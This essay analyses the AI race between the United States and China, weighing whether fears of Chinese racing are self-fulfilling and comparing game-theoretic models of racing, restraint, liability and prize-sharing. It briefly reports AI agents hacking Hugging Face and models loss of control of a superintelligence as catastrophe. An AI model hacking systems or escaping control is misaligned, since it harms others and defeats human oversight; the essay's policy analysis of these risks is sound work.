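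Kennedy expanded the American missile force anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the large Soviet force that Americans had wrongly feared a decade earlier now existed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen the American build-up, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so many nuclear weapons if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

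But the Soviet Union might have built those missiles whatever the Americans did. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, took this view in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If Brown was right, the Soviet Union resembled the country that spends 90 whatever it expects. Counting missiles can't show whether he was right, because the number would rise either way.

In both cases the Americans learned that they had overestimated their rival, but continued their weapons programmes. By then they had spent a great deal of money and found other uses for the weapons. The best time to correct a mistaken belief about a rival is therefore before starting a large programme based on it.

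### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The belief that China is racing to superintelligence could be a similar mistake. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which could encourage people to neglect safety or could make conflict more likely. In a later book chapter, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

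Chinese policy gives this view a good deal of support. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that most of the government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national goal but wanted to get AI into use across the economy. Transformer found much the same in May 2026. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI.

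China's spending and use of computing power also suggest that the state is not racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that the government had made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a serious state project would require. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had raised around $2 billion from investors, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Many prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that adding computing power to language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks a true AGI would have to interact with the physical world.

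Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further in 2025, arguing that nobody was yet in a race to AGI, including the United States. They would have expected a race to involve heavy government investment and strict secrecy. Instead, governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies let anyone download many of their best models.

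China set a goal in 2017 of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) reports that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that the country should "secure a competitive edge in AI". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect such advice in a race.

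The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and predicts that they will follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence.

China's modest spending could reflect either a lack of interest in AGI or a lack of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If a lack of chips is the reason, they might spend much more once they had them. A government project could also be secret, as the American atomic project was.

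The case that China isn't racing also rests on fewer independent judgements than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China and the research behind the one in Transformer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite his work both in their own paper and in the one they wrote with Rendall. However, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment and the Brookings Institution have reached similar views.

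Many of the people who claim that China is racing stand to gain from saying so, which weakens the claim. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Biggs lists this kind of self-interest among the reasons false beliefs spread, though people who stand to gain from a claim can still be right.

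The evidence suggests that China competes hard in AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but that its government has not made superintelligence its goal, though that could change. Since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, the United States has eased some limits on selling advanced chips to China but tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies abroad, and American laboratories have made their models harder to copy. If China responds to the new barriers with more secrecy and a larger state effort, people who always believed in the race will feel vindicated, but Ó hÉigeartaigh could equally say that they provoked it.

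Few people doubt that American companies are racing one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke agree that they are, and argue that the companies use China as a justification. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Changing American beliefs about China would not end the race between companies, but would remove one of the companies' main arguments against regulation.

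### Whether the race would happen anyway

The main objection to Harris's third premise is that AI is so valuable that companies and governments would race whatever they believed. Another essay for the Lowy Institute argues that the first country to build AGI would gain such an advantage that two rival governments each have a reason to launch an unsafe system rather than let the other deploy first. It describes them as trapped in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is dangerous but are more afraid of losing.

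Recent American politics lends the objection some support. Biggs suggests testing for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking whether people would act differently if only their belief changed. The change from President Biden to President Trump was a rough version of this test. According to Transformer, important officials under Biden thought that AGI might be close and that whoever built it first would dominate. Some of Trump's advisers disagreed, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Yet the new administration still talked of winning a race, which it now defined as getting the world to use American technology. The change of belief affected policy, since the administration loosened some limits on selling chips to China. But it did not lead anyone to slow down.

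One reply is that the "suicide region" depends on beliefs about the rival. A government that would launch an unsafe system only to stop another country from launching one first has no reason to do so if it is confident that the other country is holding back. A company, however, can want profit whatever its rivals do.

Another reply is that profit and military value may explain why people compete without explaining how recklessly they do it. Suppose that AI is valuable enough for each country to spend 50 even if it has nothing to fear, and that each spends 90 if it expects the other to spend 70 or more. It is no longer an equilibrium for both to spend 10, but it is one for both to spend 50 or both to spend 90. Changing beliefs would then not end the competition, which supports the objection, but beliefs would still determine how intense it is, as Harris argues. Arbel and Tokson similarly expect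 that without the idea of a race, AI development would continue under ordinary competitive pressure, but with more time for testing and safeguards.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that the prize is smaller than people think, because rivals soon copy any breakthrough. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Recursive self-improvement could make a lead last longer, but they expect diminishing returns to limit it. That expectation is less secure now that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

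Pointing out that a belief is false may not be enough to stop it from fulfilling itself. Merton scorned the hope that education alone could break such a cycle, and thought that institutions had to remove the reason for the fear. His example was deposit insurance, under which the government promises to repay customers if their bank fails, so they have no need to rush to withdraw their money. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the period around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking reforms, the average was 28.

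Deposit insurance probably deserves only part of the credit. Biggs reports that earlier state schemes roughly halved the bank suspensions that regulators blamed on runs, but runs had caused only a small share of all suspensions. Insurance can calm depositors but can't fix a bad bank. Under a comparable arrangement for AI, a country that held back would be protected from being overtaken by one that didn't. This could reduce racing driven by fear, but companies and governments would still want the profits and the power.

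## Whether racing is each side's best reply

Much of the disagreement about whether anyone can stop the AI race is about whether the competitors are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a government that was certain its rival was holding back from building superintelligence would hold back too, so an agreement between them could last. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race anyway. Each side would then have a reason to break any agreement, even though both would be better off keeping it.

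### Building weapons and firing them

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story behind the name to explain the game to psychologists. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a shorter sentence by betraying him, but if both betray, they serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

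Building nuclear weapons can work the same way. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple example in which building the weapons costs 1 and a country that has them can take 2 from a country that doesn't. Each cell gives country A's payoff and then country B's.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

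If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 2 by refraining. Building is each country's best reply either way, so the only equilibrium is for both to build, though both would prefer that neither did. Promising to refrain doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking the promise even if it were sure the other would keep it. An agreement can hold only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for building.

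Once both countries have the weapons, deciding whether to fire them is a different game. Suppose each can hit back after an attack, but a country that fires can destroy some of the other's missiles.

| | B holds fire | B fires |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A fires** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B holds fire, A does best to hold fire too, since attacking would bring retaliation. If B fires, A does better to fire as well, because it then loses 4 instead of 5. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry.

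An assurance game has two equilibria, one where both players hold back and one where both race, and both players prefer the first. If both hold back, neither gains by racing, so an agreement to hold back needs no penalties. But each has to be confident enough that the other will keep the agreement, because a player who holds back alone gets the worst outcome.

### When the danger makes restraint the best reply

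People who think the AI race is unstoppable often reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country could break out of it too easily and gain too much. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the probability of catastrophe was "well north of 50%".

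The philosophy teacher replies that a country can be deterred by the danger of destroying itself, even if nobody can retaliate. A small model illustrates this. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth −*W*, because the winner uses its superintelligence to take from the loser. Whoever builds the superintelligence loses control of it with probability *p*, and that catastrophe is worth −*D* to everyone. If both sides race, each is equally likely to win. If neither races, both get 0.

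The table gives one side's average payoff, first as a formula and then for *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, which makes catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Outcome | Payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | 0.5 | −1 |
| It holds back alone | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both race | −*pD* | −0.45 | −1.8 |

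If the other side is racing, racing too is always the better choice, as long as the winner has any chance of keeping control. The danger, *pD*, is the same whether one side races or both do, so it cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the chance to win instead of lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a much more pessimistic model on a similar cancellation.

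If the other side is holding back, the danger does affect which choice is better. Racing is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, that threshold is 10%. At 5%, racing alone is worth 0.5, so racing is better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it is worth −1, so holding back is better and the game is an assurance game.

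The worse catastrophe is compared with winning, the less risk it takes to make restraint the best reply to restraint. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough. Ash's threshold of 50% is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses if both sides hold back. So it stays the same even if Treasury Secretary Bessent is right that nothing else would matter if China won.

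According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the heads of the leading companies take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be possible. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that it is probably not negligible. These statements don't settle the matter, because a probability can be above zero and still be far below the threshold. Even 10% is high enough only for someone who thinks catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The paper considers a factor of nine conservative, since catastrophe probably means extinction.

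In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They accept the assumptions of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. But they argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. If they could steal its results, the United States would gain no lead. Otherwise, they might attack its data centres. Such a sudden advantage would also require AI to improve very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system might have enough power to overthrow their own government.

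Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They also show how a government in that position could still decide to race. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, building is the safer choice. But if they thought the chance of China building one was 5%, they would hold back, even though they would still see a 10% risk of losing control.

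Whether racing is each side's best reply depends largely on whether governments want only to survive. A government that also wants to dominate others has something to gain by racing against a rival that holds back. Whether it would race depends on how likely it is to lose control of its AI, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that probability.

### Whether winning is worth less than it seems

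Restraint also becomes more attractive if the prize is smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs represent the view of people who favour racing. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, to account for its dangers. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a racing rival still has a higher payoff than holding back alone. They then lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. With this change, a country whose rival holds back no longer gains anything by racing.

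It loses nothing by racing either, so these numbers are exactly on the boundary between the two games. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and the numbers don't reflect the possibility that extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, the payoff of racing alone should be even lower, because a country can lose control of its AI even when no other country is racing.

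They doubt the prize mainly because a small lead may not bring much power. They picture AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Keeping a large lead would be hard, because rivals can steal models. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only the top level would keep out a determined operation by a powerful state. A country about to fall hopelessly behind could also sabotage its rival's data centres or fire missiles at them.

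If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead could grow before rivals had time for theft or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rapid progress would also make losing control of the AI more likely, and a country that has lost control has no advantage. This is a good reply if the danger increases with speed, but it won't persuade someone who is confident of keeping control.

This argument is somewhat weaker than when it was written, because the American lead has grown, but a lead of a few months may still be too small for military domination. The same lead can be plenty for a company that wants to win customers, so the argument works better for governments than for companies.

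Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list catastrophes that could happen even if engineers learned to control AI perfectly. For example, a country might start a war to stop its rival from finishing first, or people might gradually give AI systems so much authority that they could no longer take it back. If these outcomes would ruin the winner too, they count toward *p* and make it more likely that *p* is above the threshold.

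### When restraint still ends with a winner

So far, mutual restraint has meant that nobody builds the dangerous system. Many proposals would only slow development, so somebody still builds it first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this kind of restraint for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster pace that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will develop AGI whatever they choose.

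Coming first is worth *F* to a country, and coming second is worth *S*. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one speeds up, the slower one's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. A country that speeds up alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and an assurance game if it is smaller.

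Suppose coming first is worth 10 to a country and coming second is worth 2. If speeding up while the other country does not raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, it gains a quarter of the difference between first and second place, or 2. The countries can keep to a slower pace only if the harm to each from the added danger is greater than 2. If coming second were worth 6, the gain from speeding up would fall to 1.

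In this model, the fear of losing does affect whether restraint is the best reply to restraint. Bessent's fear of a Chinese victory is a better argument against pacing than against a complete halt, because pacing leaves each side with an even chance of losing and a reason to improve its odds. A halt avoids this only if both sides expect it to last. If they expect the race to resume, each has a reason to prepare for it in secret.

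Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens when the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate if they expect to keep playing indefinitely, because each can punish the other later for cheating. AGI weakens that threat because its arrival ends the game. Cooperation is easier if AGI seems far away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, so signs that AGI is close make restraint harder to sustain.

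*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, is more pessimistic about repetition. Its model begins as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes their rivalry worse, as does the prospect of new "wonder weapons" or a preemptive strike. But Root, too, finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

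### Leaders and laggards

The United States and China are not equally close to superintelligence, and a country that is ahead has different reasons to race from one that is behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model around this difference. It has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
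- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes the result of the race harder to predict.

Each country either races or pauses. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if it paused. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In recent surveys, 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%.

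Depending on the four variables, the two countries end up in one of four "worlds".

| World | What the countries do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Catastrophe would cost so much that racing is never worthwhile |
| Trust | Each pauses if the other does, and races if the other does | Catastrophe would cost enough to deter a country from racing alone, but not from joining a race |
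| Preemption | Both race | The fear of losing outweighs the fear of catastrophe |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader will probably win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

Trust is an assurance game, and Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues find that Preemption is most likely when the countries are nearly level, and an example worked from their formulas shows why. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low, and a catastrophe is 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning if both pause. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%. If a safe win is worth 1, its average payoff is 0.51 even with the risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the 0.50 it would get if both paused. The other country has the same incentive, so both race and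 get only 0.20 each.

Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader has little to gain by racing, so it does better to pause. The laggard has only a 12% chance if both pause but 38% if it alone races, and it is willing to accept the danger for that gain. This lowers the leader's chance to 62%, but the leader still does slightly better by pausing than by joining a race that could end in catastrophe.

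A larger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less so. For equal rivals, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. For the laggard in this example, it has to be about 3.6 times as bad. Amodei's idea that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China fits the leader's incentives, but China, as the laggard, has strong reason to use the time to catch up. Its shortage of advanced chips may prevent it from doing so.

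A smaller prize also makes a pause easier to sustain. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, equal rivals can sustain a pause once catastrophe is about 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, half the earlier figure. Greater technological uncertainty has a similar effect, because racing then does less to improve a country's odds of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so it measures how much winning depends on luck.

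A pause in this model is also much milder than a permanent ban, since one side still eventually builds a superintelligence safely. Assuming that a pause removes all the danger favours pausing. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A third is Dung, so the paper's agreement with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is not independent confirmation.

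### Whose payoffs count

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker, but a president has to win elections, and a chief executive has to satisfy investors. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let someone live almost forever who would otherwise grow old and die. If winning is worth 9 to a leader instead of 1, and catastrophe is still a loss of 9, the risk of catastrophe needed to justify restraint rises from 10% to 50%. The leader could then face a prisoner's dilemma even if the country faces an assurance game.

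Holding back may also cause losses, though the essay's model sets the value of mutual restraint at 0. A company that holds back may lose revenue, and patients may wait longer for new medicines. If *W* is 1, *D* is 9 and each side loses 1 by holding back, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. If the risk is low enough, people who expect AI to benefit even the loser may prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Those people face no dilemma and have no reason to want an agreement.

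The essay's model also makes restraint look harder than it may be by assuming that *p* is the same whether one side races or both do. A second racer would probably pressure the first to take more risks, and its own system might escape control as well. Suppose the risk is 20% with one racer and 30% with two. A mutual race is then worth −2.7 to each side, slightly worse than the −2.6 a side gets by holding back while the other races. Each side would do best to hold back whether or not the other raced.

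More players make restraint even harder. If ten companies could each build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 90% chance of preferring restraint as long as the others held back, there would be only about a 35% chance that all ten preferred it. Governments can reduce this problem by regulating the companies in their own countries, so that fewer parties have to agree.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that governments may not weigh the danger as these models assume. The paper measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On this measure, slowing down to improve safety always makes a country less secure if its rival carries on, so both countries cut safety to a minimum. The formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, which the paper justifies on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate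 danger, while losing control of AI lies in the future.

Governments may really behave this way. If leaders give a future catastrophe only a tenth of its true weight, a *D* of 9 becomes 0.9, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 53%. They would then race at levels of risk they would reject if they expected the catastrophe tomorrow. But that choice would depend on how they weigh the future, so it could change if the danger came to seem closer.

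Each side acts on the payoffs it perceives, even if it is wrong about them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against assuming that racing is in people's interests because they are doing it. Chess champions who play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers are making a mistake. Grace compares AI companies to cities that are each rushing to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers.

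Grace's warning also applies in the other direction. Competitors in an assurance game will race if they expect each other to, so their current behaviour can't show which game they are in.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see an uncontrolled superintelligence as a serious threat. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks later that year. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. Its signature shows that it thinks the risk is above zero, but not that it thinks the risk is high enough to make it hold back.

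Both sides' risk estimates also have to be above that threshold. Suppose winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9, as before, but one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The more optimistic government will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too. One optimistic government that is able to win is enough to keep the race going, even if all the others would prefer to stop.

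## Why a graver danger may not slow the race

The finance researcher David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026) that the threat of a worse AI catastrophe does not necessarily make companies and governments more willing to hold back. In Tan's model, two countries that are already racing will deploy AGI just as early if the catastrophe would kill everyone as they would if it would only cost money.

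### A loss that winner and loser share

The model is a preemption game, meaning that each player decides when to act and wants to act before the other. AGI is worth *V* to the country that deploys it first, and deploying it costs *I*. With probability *p* the AGI escapes control, and the catastrophe costs each country *D*. If the country that comes second gets no share of the prize, the average payoffs are:

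- (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I* for deploying first
- −*pD* for coming second.

A country that waits still risks the catastrophe, because its rival's AGI would harm it as much as its own would. The term −*pD* is therefore in both payoffs and cancels when the country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/(1 − *p*), which doesn't depend on *D*.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 1 and carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe in which each country loses 20. Each country will then deploy once AGI is worth more than 1.25. If AGI is worth 4, the average payoff is −1.8 for deploying first and −4 for coming second. Both are worse than the 0 each country would get if nobody deployed, but deploying first is better than coming second by 2.2. If each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe instead, the payoffs fall to −17.8 and −20, and the difference is still 2.2.

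A country with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing and wait until *V* was above (*I* + *pD*)/(1 − *p*), which is 6.25 in the example. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 1.25 to 6.25, the suicide region. Inside it, a country deploys AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. When the harm from a catastrophe rises from 20 to 100, the lower threshold stays at 1.25 but the upper one rises to 26.25, so the suicide region becomes five times as wide.

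Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides not to launch a first strike can expect to survive, so it compares the dangers of attacking with a payoff of about 0. A more destructive war would therefore make the country less willing to attack.

Tan's formula depends on the probability of catastrophe, *p*, but not on how bad the catastrophe would be. If *p* rises from 20% to 60%, each country waits until AGI is worth 2.5 instead of 1.25. But it waits longer only because it is less likely to enjoy the prize.

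A graver danger can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. Suppose a country puts the risk at 20% if it deploys first and 25% if its rival does. It then believes that deploying first cuts the chance of losing 20 by 5 percentage points, which is worth 1. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the country would go ahead even if AGI were worth almost nothing. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium, and sees the same reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman justify building a technology they consider dangerous.

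Tan expects a limited disaster, or "warning shot", to change little by itself, because it would raise people's estimates of *D*, which has no effect on when they deploy. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals. Some people hope such a disaster would frighten countries into cooperating, but it would help only if governments responded by changing the payoffs.

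That prediction depends on what people learn from the disaster. If they concluded that AI was harder to control than they had thought, their estimate of *p* would rise too, and they would wait longer. OpenAI paused part of its model development after its agents hacked Hugging Face, but a partial pause by one company is weak evidence.

Tan also notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of extinction. This fits the model, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the people in charge thought the warnings were exaggerated.

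### Charging the winner or sharing the prize

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI pay for it. Only the country that deploys it would bear this liability, so it wouldn't cancel out.

Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so the developer would have to deposit the money beforehand and would lose it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, a liability of *L* raises the threshold for deploying from *I*/(1 − *p*) to (*I* + *pL*)/(1 − *p*). If *L* equals *D*, the threshold is the same as for a country with no rival, and the suicide region disappears. Tan sets the target liability at 2*D* because a catastrophe would harm both countries, and someone who cared about both would count the loss twice.

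Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The formula probably overstates the sum needed, since it is based on the developer losing the deposit only if the AGI proves unsafe, whereas under the proposal the developer would lose it after any uncertified launch. A guaranteed loss of 4 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 20. Even too small a deposit would delay deployment somewhat. But a country that expected total dominance from AGI might willingly forfeit the money, and no existing authority could demand a deposit from both the United States and China.

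Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share *S* of the prize. The threshold then becomes *I*/((1 − *p*)(1 − 2*S*)), which grows without limit as *S* approaches one half, because countries that will split the prize equally gain nothing by coming first. In the example, a share of 44% would eliminate the suicide region if the loss from a catastrophe is 20, and 49% would if the loss is 100. The countries would have to agree on the split in advance, and a winner that could dominate everyone else might not honour it.

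*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows a rough comparison of the two remedies. In its model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Gan assumes that the risk of catastrophe is 75% if they race. In the model, this risk falls to 12% if being faster no longer helps a company win the prize, which is roughly what sharing the prize would achieve. It falls only to 33% if each company has to count all the danger that its own research adds, as it would under well-designed liability. It falls to 6% under a common rule on how fast the companies develop AI.

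The ranking reverses when Gan assumes a 25% risk instead, so that counting the danger in full slows the companies more than removing the contest for the prize does. Both starting figures are assumptions, so the results can't show which remedy would work better in practice, but they suggest that neither is enough alone.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a third way to close the suicide region. An intermediary would arrange for laboratories to share computing power and data. Because sharing speeds up AI progress and so raises the risk of catastrophe, the intermediary would charge a fee to cover the added risk. Laboratories that cheated would lose access to later deals. The scheme works only if sharing is worth much more to the laboratories than the fee, and if it starts before AI progress becomes too fast.

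### Whether both sides can still hold back

The danger also cancels out in the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, but only when the rival is racing. If the rival holds back, the danger can make restraint the better choice.

In Tan's model, waiting means letting the rival deploy, and no country can choose an outcome in which nobody does. Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough danger can make restraint stable, but Tan explains that they were describing countries that had not yet started to race. The countries in Tan's model are already racing, and each assumes the other will continue.

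The models therefore use the same arithmetic but different assumptions about whether a country in a race can still persuade its rival to stop. Tan accepts that it sometimes could. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years from being able to deploy AGI, a country could stop worrying about coming second and deploy only when doing so was worthwhile in itself. Tan expects the problem to return near the end of the race, when a country might launch an unsafe system because it saw that its rival was about to succeed.

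Tan's comparison also leaves out the main benefit of waiting. In the model, AGI becomes safer the longer people work on safety, but *p* is the same for the country that deploys first and the one that comes second. If both countries waited another year, *p* would fall for both.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this kind of joint waiting. In the model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

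When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. When it is moderate, they may either race or hold their progress to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, because the leading company would gain by holding to the pace of safety research for a while even if its rival never slowed down. If a company's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, the risk needed to rule out a permanent race is twice the risk needed to make holding to that pace possible.

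This result is about disasters becoming more likely, not more severe, so it doesn't refute Tan's cancellation. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that falling behind only reduces a company's earnings, whereas Tan assumes that the company loses everything. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but that is doubtful if either government believes it would lose its independence by coming second.

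### When joining the race adds to the danger

The catastrophe cancels out of these comparisons only if a second racer adds no risk. In the essay's model, winning is worth *W*, losing −*W* and catastrophe −*D*. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *p* when one country races and a higher *q* when both do. If the rival races, racing is worth −*qD* and holding back is worth −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so holding back is better when *q* − *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*/*D*.

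Suppose *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and a lone racer creates a 10% risk. A country that holds back while its rival races gets −1.8 on average. If it joins and the risk rises to 15%, it gets −1.35, so joining is better. If the risk rises to 25%, it gets −2.25 and would do better to stay out. The two choices are equal at 20%, so a country should pause even against a racing rival if joining would more than double the risk.

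If each additional racer makes a catastrophe more likely, a graver danger can slow the race. When *D*, the size of the catastrophe, is 99 instead of 9, a country does better to stay out even if joining would raise the risk only from 10% to 11%.

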